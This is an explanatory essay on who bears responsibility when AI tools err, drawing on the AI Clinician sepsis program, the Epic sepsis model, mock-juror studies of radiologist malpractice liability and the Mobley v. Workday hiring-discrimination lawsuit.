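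Even grouping data into four-hour blocks may mislead. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained programs to give insulin to simulated diabetic patients, which let the researchers compare retrospective estimates of the programs' performance with the simulated results. Programs trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. The retrospective estimates for programs trained on data in blocks were between one and a half and three times too optimistic. One reason is that if a doctor raises a dose because of an earlier reading in the same block, the reading can look like a result of the dose. The size of the error may be different for sepsis, because the study tested insulin dosing in a simulation simpler than a hospital ward.

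Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that the program was ready for patients. In their 2019 reply, they called it "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and said it needed prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients. Such testing is still rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind of learning from 2016 to 2026 and found that 45 had used only historical data and three had run a trial on people. In January 2026 the program's lead author, Komorowski, questioned one of the field's basic assumptions in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, written with Rincon and colleagues. They argue that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a life, and that data which label every death a failure bias programs towards more aggressive treatment. A penalty of 100 points for every death labels deaths this way, although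 the 2018 study excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment.

### What the doctor controls and understands

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, use the AI Clinician as their example because its developers intended it only to advise doctors. They start from control and knowledge, the two conditions for responsibility that Coeckelbergh traced to Aristotle. A doctor who decides whether to follow a recommendation meets both conditions for that final choice. The paper considers this account incomplete because the program has already interpreted the data, and interpretation is a large part of what doctors do.

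The doctor's control is weaker because she cannot change how the program reaches its recommendation or be sure that it reflects her intentions. Electronic records do not capture all the fluid a patient loses, so the program could recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. She might ignore a bizarre blood result as a laboratory mistake, while the program treats it as accurate. Since the program uses only the patient's current state, it may recommend a sudden change of dose that no doctor who had followed the patient overnight would make.

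Her understanding is weaker because she often cannot find out why the program recommended a particular dose. She also has no agreed standard to check the dose against, because doctors treat sepsis in different ways and best practice has been moving from fluids towards vasopressors.

Habli and colleagues argue that a clinician who is expected to judge a program's sepsis advice for herself faces a dilemma. If she takes the time to reach her own view of every dose, the program adds little. If she accepts its advice without doing so, she gives up more of the control and understanding that would make it fair to blame her. The dilemma seems to me too simple in one respect.

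A clinician could write down her own dose before looking at the program's recommendation, and think again only if the two differ. Using the program as a second opinion in this way would catch some mistakes but save her no time, and hospitals often buy software to save time.

Safety engineers, who have to show that a system is acceptably safe before anyone uses it, are in a similar position. They cannot specify everything that good sepsis treatment involves, so they struggle to estimate the risk to patients, which limits how far they can reduce it. Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers to share moral accountability with doctors. They also admit that none of these people robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability, and conclude that the conception of responsibility needs updating. Experiments with mock jurors have tested how far the public would blame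 the doctor anyway.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, are less willing to weaken the link between people and outcomes. Like Nissenbaum, they hold that software cannot bear blame; their reason is that it is not aware of its decisions as its own. They place the duties on those who design, make, sell and use it. The two papers agree on more than their language suggests, since both would support questioning the developer as well as the doctor, and neither would support treating "the program recommended it" as a full answer to a patient's family.

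### A safety case that changes after deployment

Habli and colleagues also propose a practical remedy based on the safety case, or assurance case. In industries where failures can kill people, developers write this document to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Most safety cases are static, meaning the developer finishes the argument before anyone uses the system. Habli and colleagues want a dynamic one, which its owners revise as they learn how doctors, patients and software affect each other in practice. Without revision, a case that relied only on the Boston records, which date from 2001 to 2012, would describe patients and treatments from years ago.

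Habli later joined some of the AI Clinician's developers to try part of this. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Doctors had made these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, and the program would have made them at 20,079. The researchers then retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, which reduced its total to 18,929, about 12 per cent below the doctors' figure.

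The improvement is modest, and the definitions are debatable. Doctors left patients with very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the relevant cases. Some of those decisions may have been mistakes, but judging by the records, doctors often seem to have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A safety case should state such doubts, as Festor and colleagues do beside each hazard.

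Suppose a hospital did use a program like this one. Its safety case might include the following invented entries, each with an owner who must keep the evidence up to date.

| Claim | Evidence before use | Evidence during use | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program does not recommend maximum vasopressor to patients with high blood pressure | Tests on past records | A monthly count of such recommendations | The developer's safety engineer |
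| Doctors notice and stop dangerous advice | A simulation with the hospital's own staff | A senior doctor's review of a sample of accepted and rejected advice | The head of intensive care |

In March the monthly count rises from two to nine. The safety engineer finds that the hospital has started admitting patients with head injuries, whose doctors sometimes want their blood pressure kept high. She has to decide whether the program or the claim is wrong about these patients, and correct it. If she changes neither and a patient is harmed, an investigator will know whom to ask and what she had seen. The table makes it harder for her to say that she did not know, though it does not give anyone perfect control over the program.

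### What doctors did with unsafe advice

The second claim in the table depends on how doctors behave. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). Each doctor treated six simulated sepsis patients, with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen and prescribed again. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, so the study tested the doctors and not the AI Clinician. Four of the six recommendations each doctor saw were safe, and two involved extreme under- or overdosing.

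Finally, each doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 29 per cent of the 152 safe recommendations and 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe ones, so about 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The study's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe advice, 92 per cent, because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for senior doctors. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to persuade the doctor to accept the advice, and two junior doctors who had stopped it changed their minds.

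These results are encouraging about doctors who have time to think. The participants worked under no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the program prospectively, and wrote down their own dose before they saw the advice, so they took the first option in Habli's dilemma. The study did not test what tired doctors would do if they saw the recommendation first. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a moderately wrong dose would be harder to spot. Rejecting the advice is not always right either, because a program that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend what doctors would not have done.

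Developers often offer explanations to restore the doctor's understanding. The screen showed four kinds, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the same doctors looked. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice, but almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on attention to the explanations. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how much they had looked at them, so a hospital should not rely on a satisfaction survey as evidence that explanations make a program safer.

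### The Epic sepsis model

The AI Clinician remained a research project, while the Epic sepsis model went into wide use. Epic supplies electronic health records to hospitals, and its model predicts which patients are developing sepsis but does not recommend a treatment. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (2026), staff may see such predictions as pop-up alerts they must acknowledge or as indicators on a dashboard, depending on the hospital.

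Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in 2021, when hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that, in independent validation, the model identified 33 per cent of patients with sepsis, and 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition. In a hospital with 100 sepsis patients, it would miss 67 of them and flag about 240 people who did not have sepsis. Staff who see that many false alarms have good reason to start ignoring them, and then the model may not help the patients it flags correctly.

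The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it. Local training makes technical sense because hospitals differ, but it also shifts more of the developer's work to the hospital. A small rural hospital, unlike a university hospital, may not have statisticians who can do that work.

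The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had not reviewed the model, so checking it was left to Epic and the hospitals. Epic had the code and the development data, and each hospital could see whether the alerts were right for its own patients. The Michigan study shows that a hospital could test the model. It also shows that a widely used product could go a long time without a published independent test, because each hospital could assume that Epic or another customer had tested it.

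The evidence is stronger for another sepsis warning system, TREWS. The same 2025 review describes a prospective study of it across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The comparison was not randomised, and clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients they were most able to help. Even so, the developers tracked what happened after real alerts, and a dynamic safety case needs that kind of evidence.

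### The American duty to look for discrimination

A federal rule requires healthcare providers to do their own checks on any tool that supports decisions about patient care, from a paper flowchart to a machine-learning system. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule (45 CFR 92.210) in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It applies to providers that receive federal health funding, which includes most hospitals.

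As issued, the rule forbids providers to discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires them to make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify which of their tools use variables that measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Providers had until 1 May 2025 to comply with these last two duties. A hospital that used the AI Clinician would have to examine it, because age is one of its variables.

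What counts as reasonable depends partly on the provider's size and on what the developer has disclosed. A hospital that asked its supplier for the list of variables and got no answer would be in a better position than one that never asked. But the rule puts the duty on the hospital, which cannot pass it to the supplier by contract. The hospital must look for discrimination, not for error in general, so it could meet the duty while using a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of septic patients in every group.

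## How mock jurors blame radiologists who work with AI

When a malpractice suit reaches trial in the United States, a jury usually decides whether the doctor took reasonable care. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and four colleagues tested how that decision is affected when software has examined the same scan as the doctor. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI program had found it.

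### Two missed diagnoses

Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of an invented lawsuit and asked them to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed signs of lung cancer, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, explain that participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Those who answered "no" sided with the patient. Bernstein's team randomly varied what participants learned about AI.

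| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | about 64% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | about 64% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A fifth group learned that AI had found the abnormality but that half of its positive findings were false alarms. Disclosing this error rate also made participants more lenient.

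Compared with no AI, a correct alarm raised the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the brain case and somewhat less in the cancer case. A mistaken all-clear made little difference in either case, and that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein calls the first effect an "AI penalty", but it isn't obviously unfair, because the alarm is evidence that the bleed was visible and it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. A warning from a human colleague might have counted against the radiologist just as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

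Bernstein suspects that people think AI is "magic" and forgive the radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes. That fits the group who heard about false alarms, but it fits the third row of the table less well, because those participants learned that the program was rarely wrong when it cleared a scan. They may have reasoned that if such a good program missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

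The 1 per cent figure is also easy to misread. If one scan in every hundred shows a bleed, a program that clears every scan without analysing it will be wrong about 1 per cent of them. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could call an expert to point this out.

### Reading the scan before the program does

Bernstein's team ran a follow-up experiment on the order in which radiologists examine a scan and see the AI's result. Nature Health published it in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a case in which AI correctly flagged a 50-year-old emergency patient's brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient received a drug against blood clots and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan only after seeing the AI's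 result, and the other half read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after.

Of the participants who read about a single examination, 106 of 142 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. Of those who read about two examinations, 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did so, close to the 56.3 per cent who had blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the participants were responding to the difference in procedure.

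It is less clear why the procedure mattered. *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, suggests that a single examination may look like passive deference to the AI, although the radiologist in that version had overruled it. Participants may instead have thought that one look was too few, or that a disagreement was more considered if the radiologist had formed an opinion first. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed the number of examinations and their order together.

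A hospital has to pay for the time a second examination takes. AJMC (2026) also notes that it is unknown whether the routine would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### From vignettes to real claims

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the differences between groups show how the information changed people's judgements. The percentages are a poor guide to how often real radiologists would lose in court, because real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and deliberate before they vote, whereas these participants read a summary and answered one question. The researchers did not ask them whether the hospital or the developer should pay.

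Most malpractice cases settle before trial and outside the public record, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors' views still affect settlements because each side bargains with a possible verdict in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, expects the findings to help hospitals decide whether to settle.

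Experiments on a different medical decision have found a similar but smaller effect. In their vignette, a woman with ovarian cancer comes to harm after a doctor chooses her chemotherapy dose. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge the doctor, who had either accepted or rejected an AI treatment recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German physicians, because court-appointed medical experts carry great weight in German malpractice cases.

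Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The 1,202 Americans in the repeat study rated doctors who accepted an AI recommendation for the standard dose 5.45 on average, and those who rejected it 4.74. Part of that gap reflects the dose, since doctors who rejected the standard dose gave an unusual one. Among doctors who gave the same unusual dose, the average was 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if they had overruled the AI.

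When the AI recommended the unusual dose, mock jurors rated accepting and rejecting its advice about the same. A doctor who overrules a program like the AI Clinician, which often departed from normal practice, might therefore face a smaller penalty than the radiologist in Bernstein's study.

Real claims cannot yet confirm or refute these findings. Tacconelli and colleagues defend simulations partly because there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI. Claims data do explain why radiologists worry about missed diagnoses. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports a 30-year analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3 per cent of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6 per cent in other specialties. Those figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

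### When the program is wrong

A radiologist who always agreed with AI would avoid the penalty for overruling it, but would also accept its mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues showed how readily radiologists accept such mistakes. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

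*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by radiologists' experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated.

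Later studies also found that beginners are more vulnerable, but their results differ on how far experience protects a doctor. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists chose what to do next for invented patients, using written reports rather than images. Misleading AI risk estimates cut the accuracy of early-stage trainees from 77.3 to 45.3 per cent, but that of advanced trainees only from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent.

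Some radiologists are more suspicious of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings by AI or by another radiologist. The odds that they would correct a wrong reading were about twice as high if it came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did), because AI raised more false alarms. The radiologists also dismissed 13 correct AI findings of cancer. If a delayed diagnosis had harmed one of those patients and she had sued, her lawyer could have presented much the same facts as those in Bernstein's vignette.

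Fear of such a lawsuit can change a diagnosis or the follow-up. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine radiologists on scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. When AI wrongly marked a healthy vessel, the three least experienced radiologists recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, compared with nine times when they read the same scans without AI. With AI, these three also found 100 per cent of the real aneurysms, up from 69 per cent.

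The legal incentives favour that caution. If a radiologist overrules a correct alarm, the patient may sue and use the alarm as evidence. An unnecessary scan ordered because of a false alarm worries the patient and costs money, but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes this point in the Penn State article. But the pressure may fade with experience. According to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some radiologists at a British hospital service were wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray program at first but soon became comfortable overriding it.

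### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

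Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) similarly warn, in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, that clinicians may absorb legal liability for errors and injuries over which they have limited control. Several of them, including Lawton and Habli, had already called in the sepsis paper for developers and safety engineers to share accountability with doctors.

In Bernstein's headline result, the AI was right and the radiologist made the mistake, so it is not a clear example of either idea. The condition in which both missed the abnormality comes closer. Participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when no AI was involved, which suggests that people do not automatically excuse a doctor because a machine made the same error. This does not show that participants were protecting the developer, because they were asked only about the radiologist.

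Doctors seem to expect to be blamed. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of how physicians want AI tools to work, one doctor said that responsibility stayed entirely with the prescriber. The physicians wanted a drug recommendation tool to connect them with people who could independently check its output, which might also reduce their liability.

### The case for keeping the doctor liable

A doctor who uses AI as an aid still makes the final decision. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts therefore hold the doctor responsible, much as they would if the doctor misread a diagnostic test. This rule gives an injured patient a specific person to question. If each defendant could blame the others, the patient might have to understand the software to know whom to sue.

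Liability can also give doctors a reason to check. Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Insurance makes the burden more bearable, because a doctor's malpractice insurer can spread the cost of a large award across many policyholders. Insurers could also charge less for safer routines such as the double examination. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect the availability and scope of insurance to influence how much AI liability it is reasonable to impose. (The second author is Catherine Sharkey, not Noel or Amanda.)

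The argument from incentives depends on what liability rewards. If doctors are punished for overruling correct advice but face little liability for ordering an unnecessary scan, they have more incentive to agree with the program than to check carefully. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability in healthcare, concludes that following the program appears to be legally safer. Insurance does not remove this incentive, since doctors still have reasons to avoid a lawsuit that an insurer would pay for.

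### Sharing liability with hospitals and developers

Liability can be divided according to how much the software does. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* describes a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues under which the developer is liable for an error if the provider used the software properly and carefully, but the clinician is liable if the software only assisted. *Explainability matters* similarly predicts that manufacturers' liability will grow as human supervision shrinks.

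It is hard to decide when software is only an aid. Suppose a program removes scans it classifies as clearly normal, and a radiologist reads the rest. A human nominally supervises the system, but if the program removes a scan that shows a bleed, the radiologist may never see it, just as Ruth's recruiter never reached her application. A rule based on the product's label would hold the radiologist liable. It would be fairer to ask whether the radiologist had a real chance to catch the error.

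Radiologists themselves are divided over who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Suing a developer for negligence has been difficult. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers Britain and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive offers another way to hold them liable by treating software as a product.

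The hospital's share of liability depends on the conditions it sets. In a 2026 interview for the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, the philosopher David Danks warns that society may come to answer every AI mistake by insisting that a human must be accountable. He already sees signs of this in radiologists who must sign off every AI diagnosis without enough time to question it. A signature given under those conditions is a poor reason to hold the radiologist solely liable. The hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads in a shift and whether there is time to examine them before seeing the AI's result, so a court dividing the compensation would need the hospital's staffing records as well as the scan.

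## Rejected job applicants and the lawsuit against Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023. The case is one of the most closely watched American lawsuits over hiring software. Workday, which developed the software, is the only defendant, because Mobley did not sue any of the employers that had turned him down. Bernstein's mock jurors, by contrast, were asked about the radiologist's responsibility but not the software developer's. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

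### From application to rejection

Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) summarised Mobley's account of his applications. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday, and was rejected every time. One was a post at Hewlett Packard that, he says, required the same qualifications as the contract job he already had there. He applied to another company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m.

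An email like that made him suspect that no human had read his applications. "I'm smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire," he said, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. A rejection at that hour suggests that software made the decision, but an employer's own rule, such as turning away anyone without a required licence, could produce the same email.

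Mobley usually found a vacancy on another site, such as LinkedIn, and followed a link to a Workday page on the employer's website. There he opened an account and uploaded his CV or typed in his history. Some employers also set a personality test or other assessment. He alleges that people with depression and anxiety do worse on these tests, and that software can infer race and age from details such as his college and his graduation in 1995.

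*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes two of Workday's tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills listed in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Mobley alleges that the second tool, Workday Assessment Connector, learns from an employer's past choices and recommends fewer members of a protected group if the employer has disfavoured that group. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI, but they offered no evidence for this at the time.

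Workday calls the claims false. It told The Spokesman-Review (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*) that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control and that the technology considers only job qualifications. The last point would be a good answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination, but a weaker one to a claim of adverse impact, which American courts call disparate impact, because a program can put a protected group at a disadvantage through facts that look like qualifications. For example, the program that marked Ruth down for her short jobs could do so without any record that she was a carer.

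### Why the developer and not the employers

Each employer rejected Mobley once, or at most a few times, and a single rejection is very little evidence of discrimination. Lin contrasted his case with an earlier one against Uber, in which a man asked the court to infer a disparity from his own termination. Mobley could point to more than 100 decisions by employers in many industries, all of which used Workday. She compared this to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him.

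That comparison makes his evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred applications from one person are not independent, because an ordinary weakness in his CV would count against him every time. At trial he would need the success rates of whole groups of applicants. But Workday had asked Lin to dismiss the case before either side had gathered much evidence, and at that stage a judge must accept the factual allegations as true and decide only whether they make the claim plausible.

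If the fault lies in a model that hundreds of employers share, a successful lawsuit against the developer could also change the decisions of all of them, while a successful lawsuit against one employer would change only that employer's decisions. Workday says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024. Mobley alleges the kind of fault that Noel Sharkey described in a different product, which judged candidates by their likeness to an employer's successful staff.

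### How a developer can become an agent

Mobley relies on three federal statutes that apply to employers: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. But Workday was not his prospective employer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any of his theories about how the statutes applied to Workday, but she let him amend it.

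In July 2024 she accepted one of those theories. All three statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and appeal courts in other parts of the country have held agents directly liable when an employer delegates a traditional employer function to them. Rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview is such a function. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to the software, partly because Workday's website advertised that it could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A developer to which employers delegate screening can therefore be their agent, covered by the statutes as an employer is.

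Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs. In one of the precedents, a company administered an employer's retirement benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments to men, and the court held the company liable as an agent. Lin reasoned that if the law distinguished between software and people, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

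Most software companies would still not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has helped choose whom to hire. Lin distinguishes between software that helps make the choice and software that merely carries out the employer's choice.

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents liable themselves. It relied on a decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin ruled that Workday had raised the argument too late and that it would have failed anyway. An employer controls its supervisors closely and can stop them discriminating, but nobody had alleged that Workday's customers controlled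 its software in that way.

Lin's best argument was a hypothetical case that she put to Workday's lawyer. A developer secretly designs a screening tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges, then sells it to employers who don't know about the exclusion. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about it to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the developer could not be liable as an agent, nobody would be. This resembles the responsibility gap that philosophers discuss, but it has a different cause. The developer in Lin's example knew what it was doing and could escape liability only because of how the statute defined an employer.

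Mobley's other routes to liability fared less well in the same ruling.

| Route | What Lin decided in July 2024 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed the claim | Agencies find candidates for employers, and Mobley found the vacancies himself |
| Workday is an indirect employer | Did not decide | The agent theory was enough |
| Workday discriminated on purpose | Dismissed the claim, but he may ask to restore it if evidence of intent emerges | Knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm |
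| Workday aided and abetted employers, under California law | Dismissed the claim, with permission to amend it | He had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated, or that Workday knew of it |

The last row shows a drawback of suing only the developer, since a claim that Workday helped someone discriminate requires another party that discriminated. The ruling as a whole has limited reach. It comes from a single trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it concerns what Mobley alleged. Workday can still try to prove that its customers never delegated anything to it.

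### Whether employers are really in control

The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues on moral grounds for holding developers responsible in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019). In her view, a developer decides both what the software calculates and how large a part people can play in a decision. If the design keeps users from intervening, the developer takes on the responsibility those users would otherwise have had. Suppose the firm that built Ruth's program had designed it to hide every application that scored below 50. The recruiter could not have rescued any of those applicants, and the firm could hardly criticise her for that.

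The counterargument is that only employers choose the criteria. Workday says its customers can enable, disable, use or ignore the AI features, and the employer writes the job advertisement from which Candidate Skills Match takes the skills. This argument has some merit, because a developer cannot know whether a particular warehouse needs a forklift licence, or whether a recruiter will read the applications with a low match. If Workday had to answer for every criterion its customers chose, careless customers would have less reason to choose well.

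But an employer that can switch a tool off cannot necessarily choose how it works. The supermarket chose to rank its applicants, but marking down those who had held several short jobs was not its decision. An employer can answer for the skills it asked for and the weight it gave the results, but only the developer can explain a pattern that its model learned.

Martin's test also differs from Lin's. If a program has a button for overruling it, users can intervene, so Martin's argument would seem to leave much of the responsibility with them. Lin's test is whether the software takes part in the decision, which it may do even if the employer makes the final choice. In 2025 she confirmed that Mobley's claim does not depend on automatic rejections. Her test suits a case like Ruth's better, because the recruiter was free to open every application but did not have time. A developer that sells a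 ranking to save recruiters' time can expect few of them to read to the bottom of the list.

An employer that delegates its hiring remains liable for discrimination, so under the agent theory both the employer and its agent can be held responsible.

### Older applicants proceed together

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of a nationwide group. Four other applicants over 40 had joined him and described submitting hundreds of applications with almost no success. Under the age statute, people have to opt in to the group, called a collective. The test at this first stage is lenient, and passing it means only that other applicants receive notice and can join. Once both sides have gathered their evidence, Workday can ask the court to break up the collective.

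The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin had to define that phrase because Workday denied recommending anyone. An applicant qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the software either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. Lin left the two sides to work out which scores count as a recommendation. A "low" match could qualify as a denial, but she did not decide whether a "good" one would.

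Workday objected that applicants differ too much to share a case. Some had not met the minimum requirements for every job, some had left signs of their age off their applications, and some had received interviews or offers. Lin replied that the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which does not depend on whether someone would have got the job. An unqualified applicant could therefore join in asking the court to stop the practice, though qualifications might matter for compensation.

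Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. That figure includes rejections by employers that had switched off the AI features, so it doesn't measure the use of AI, let alone discrimination. Lin ruled that the group's size was no reason to keep its members from being told about the case.

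The argument over how to find these applicants showed how hard it is to check the software for what Mobley alleges, a pattern that runs across employers. Each employer can examine its own applicants. Workday stores the applications for all of the employers, but its contracts stop it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to.

The court's *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025), issued on 29 July, addressed a dispute over HiredScore, another set of Workday tools. The next day, a headline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Workday had failed to shrink the collective.

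### The rulings of 2026

Workday then argued, in January 2026, that the age statute protects existing employees, but not job applicants, from adverse impact. HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already taken that view. Lin disagreed on 6 March and let the age claims continue, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims over AI hiring* (2026). In the same order she dismissed the claims under California law and a disability claim, which the applicants then had a chance to amend. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order had changed very little.

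Law360 reported in July that Lin would not let Workday appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. The company can raise it again after a final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit then agreed with the other two appeals courts, the claim on which the collective is based would fail, regardless of the evidence about the software.

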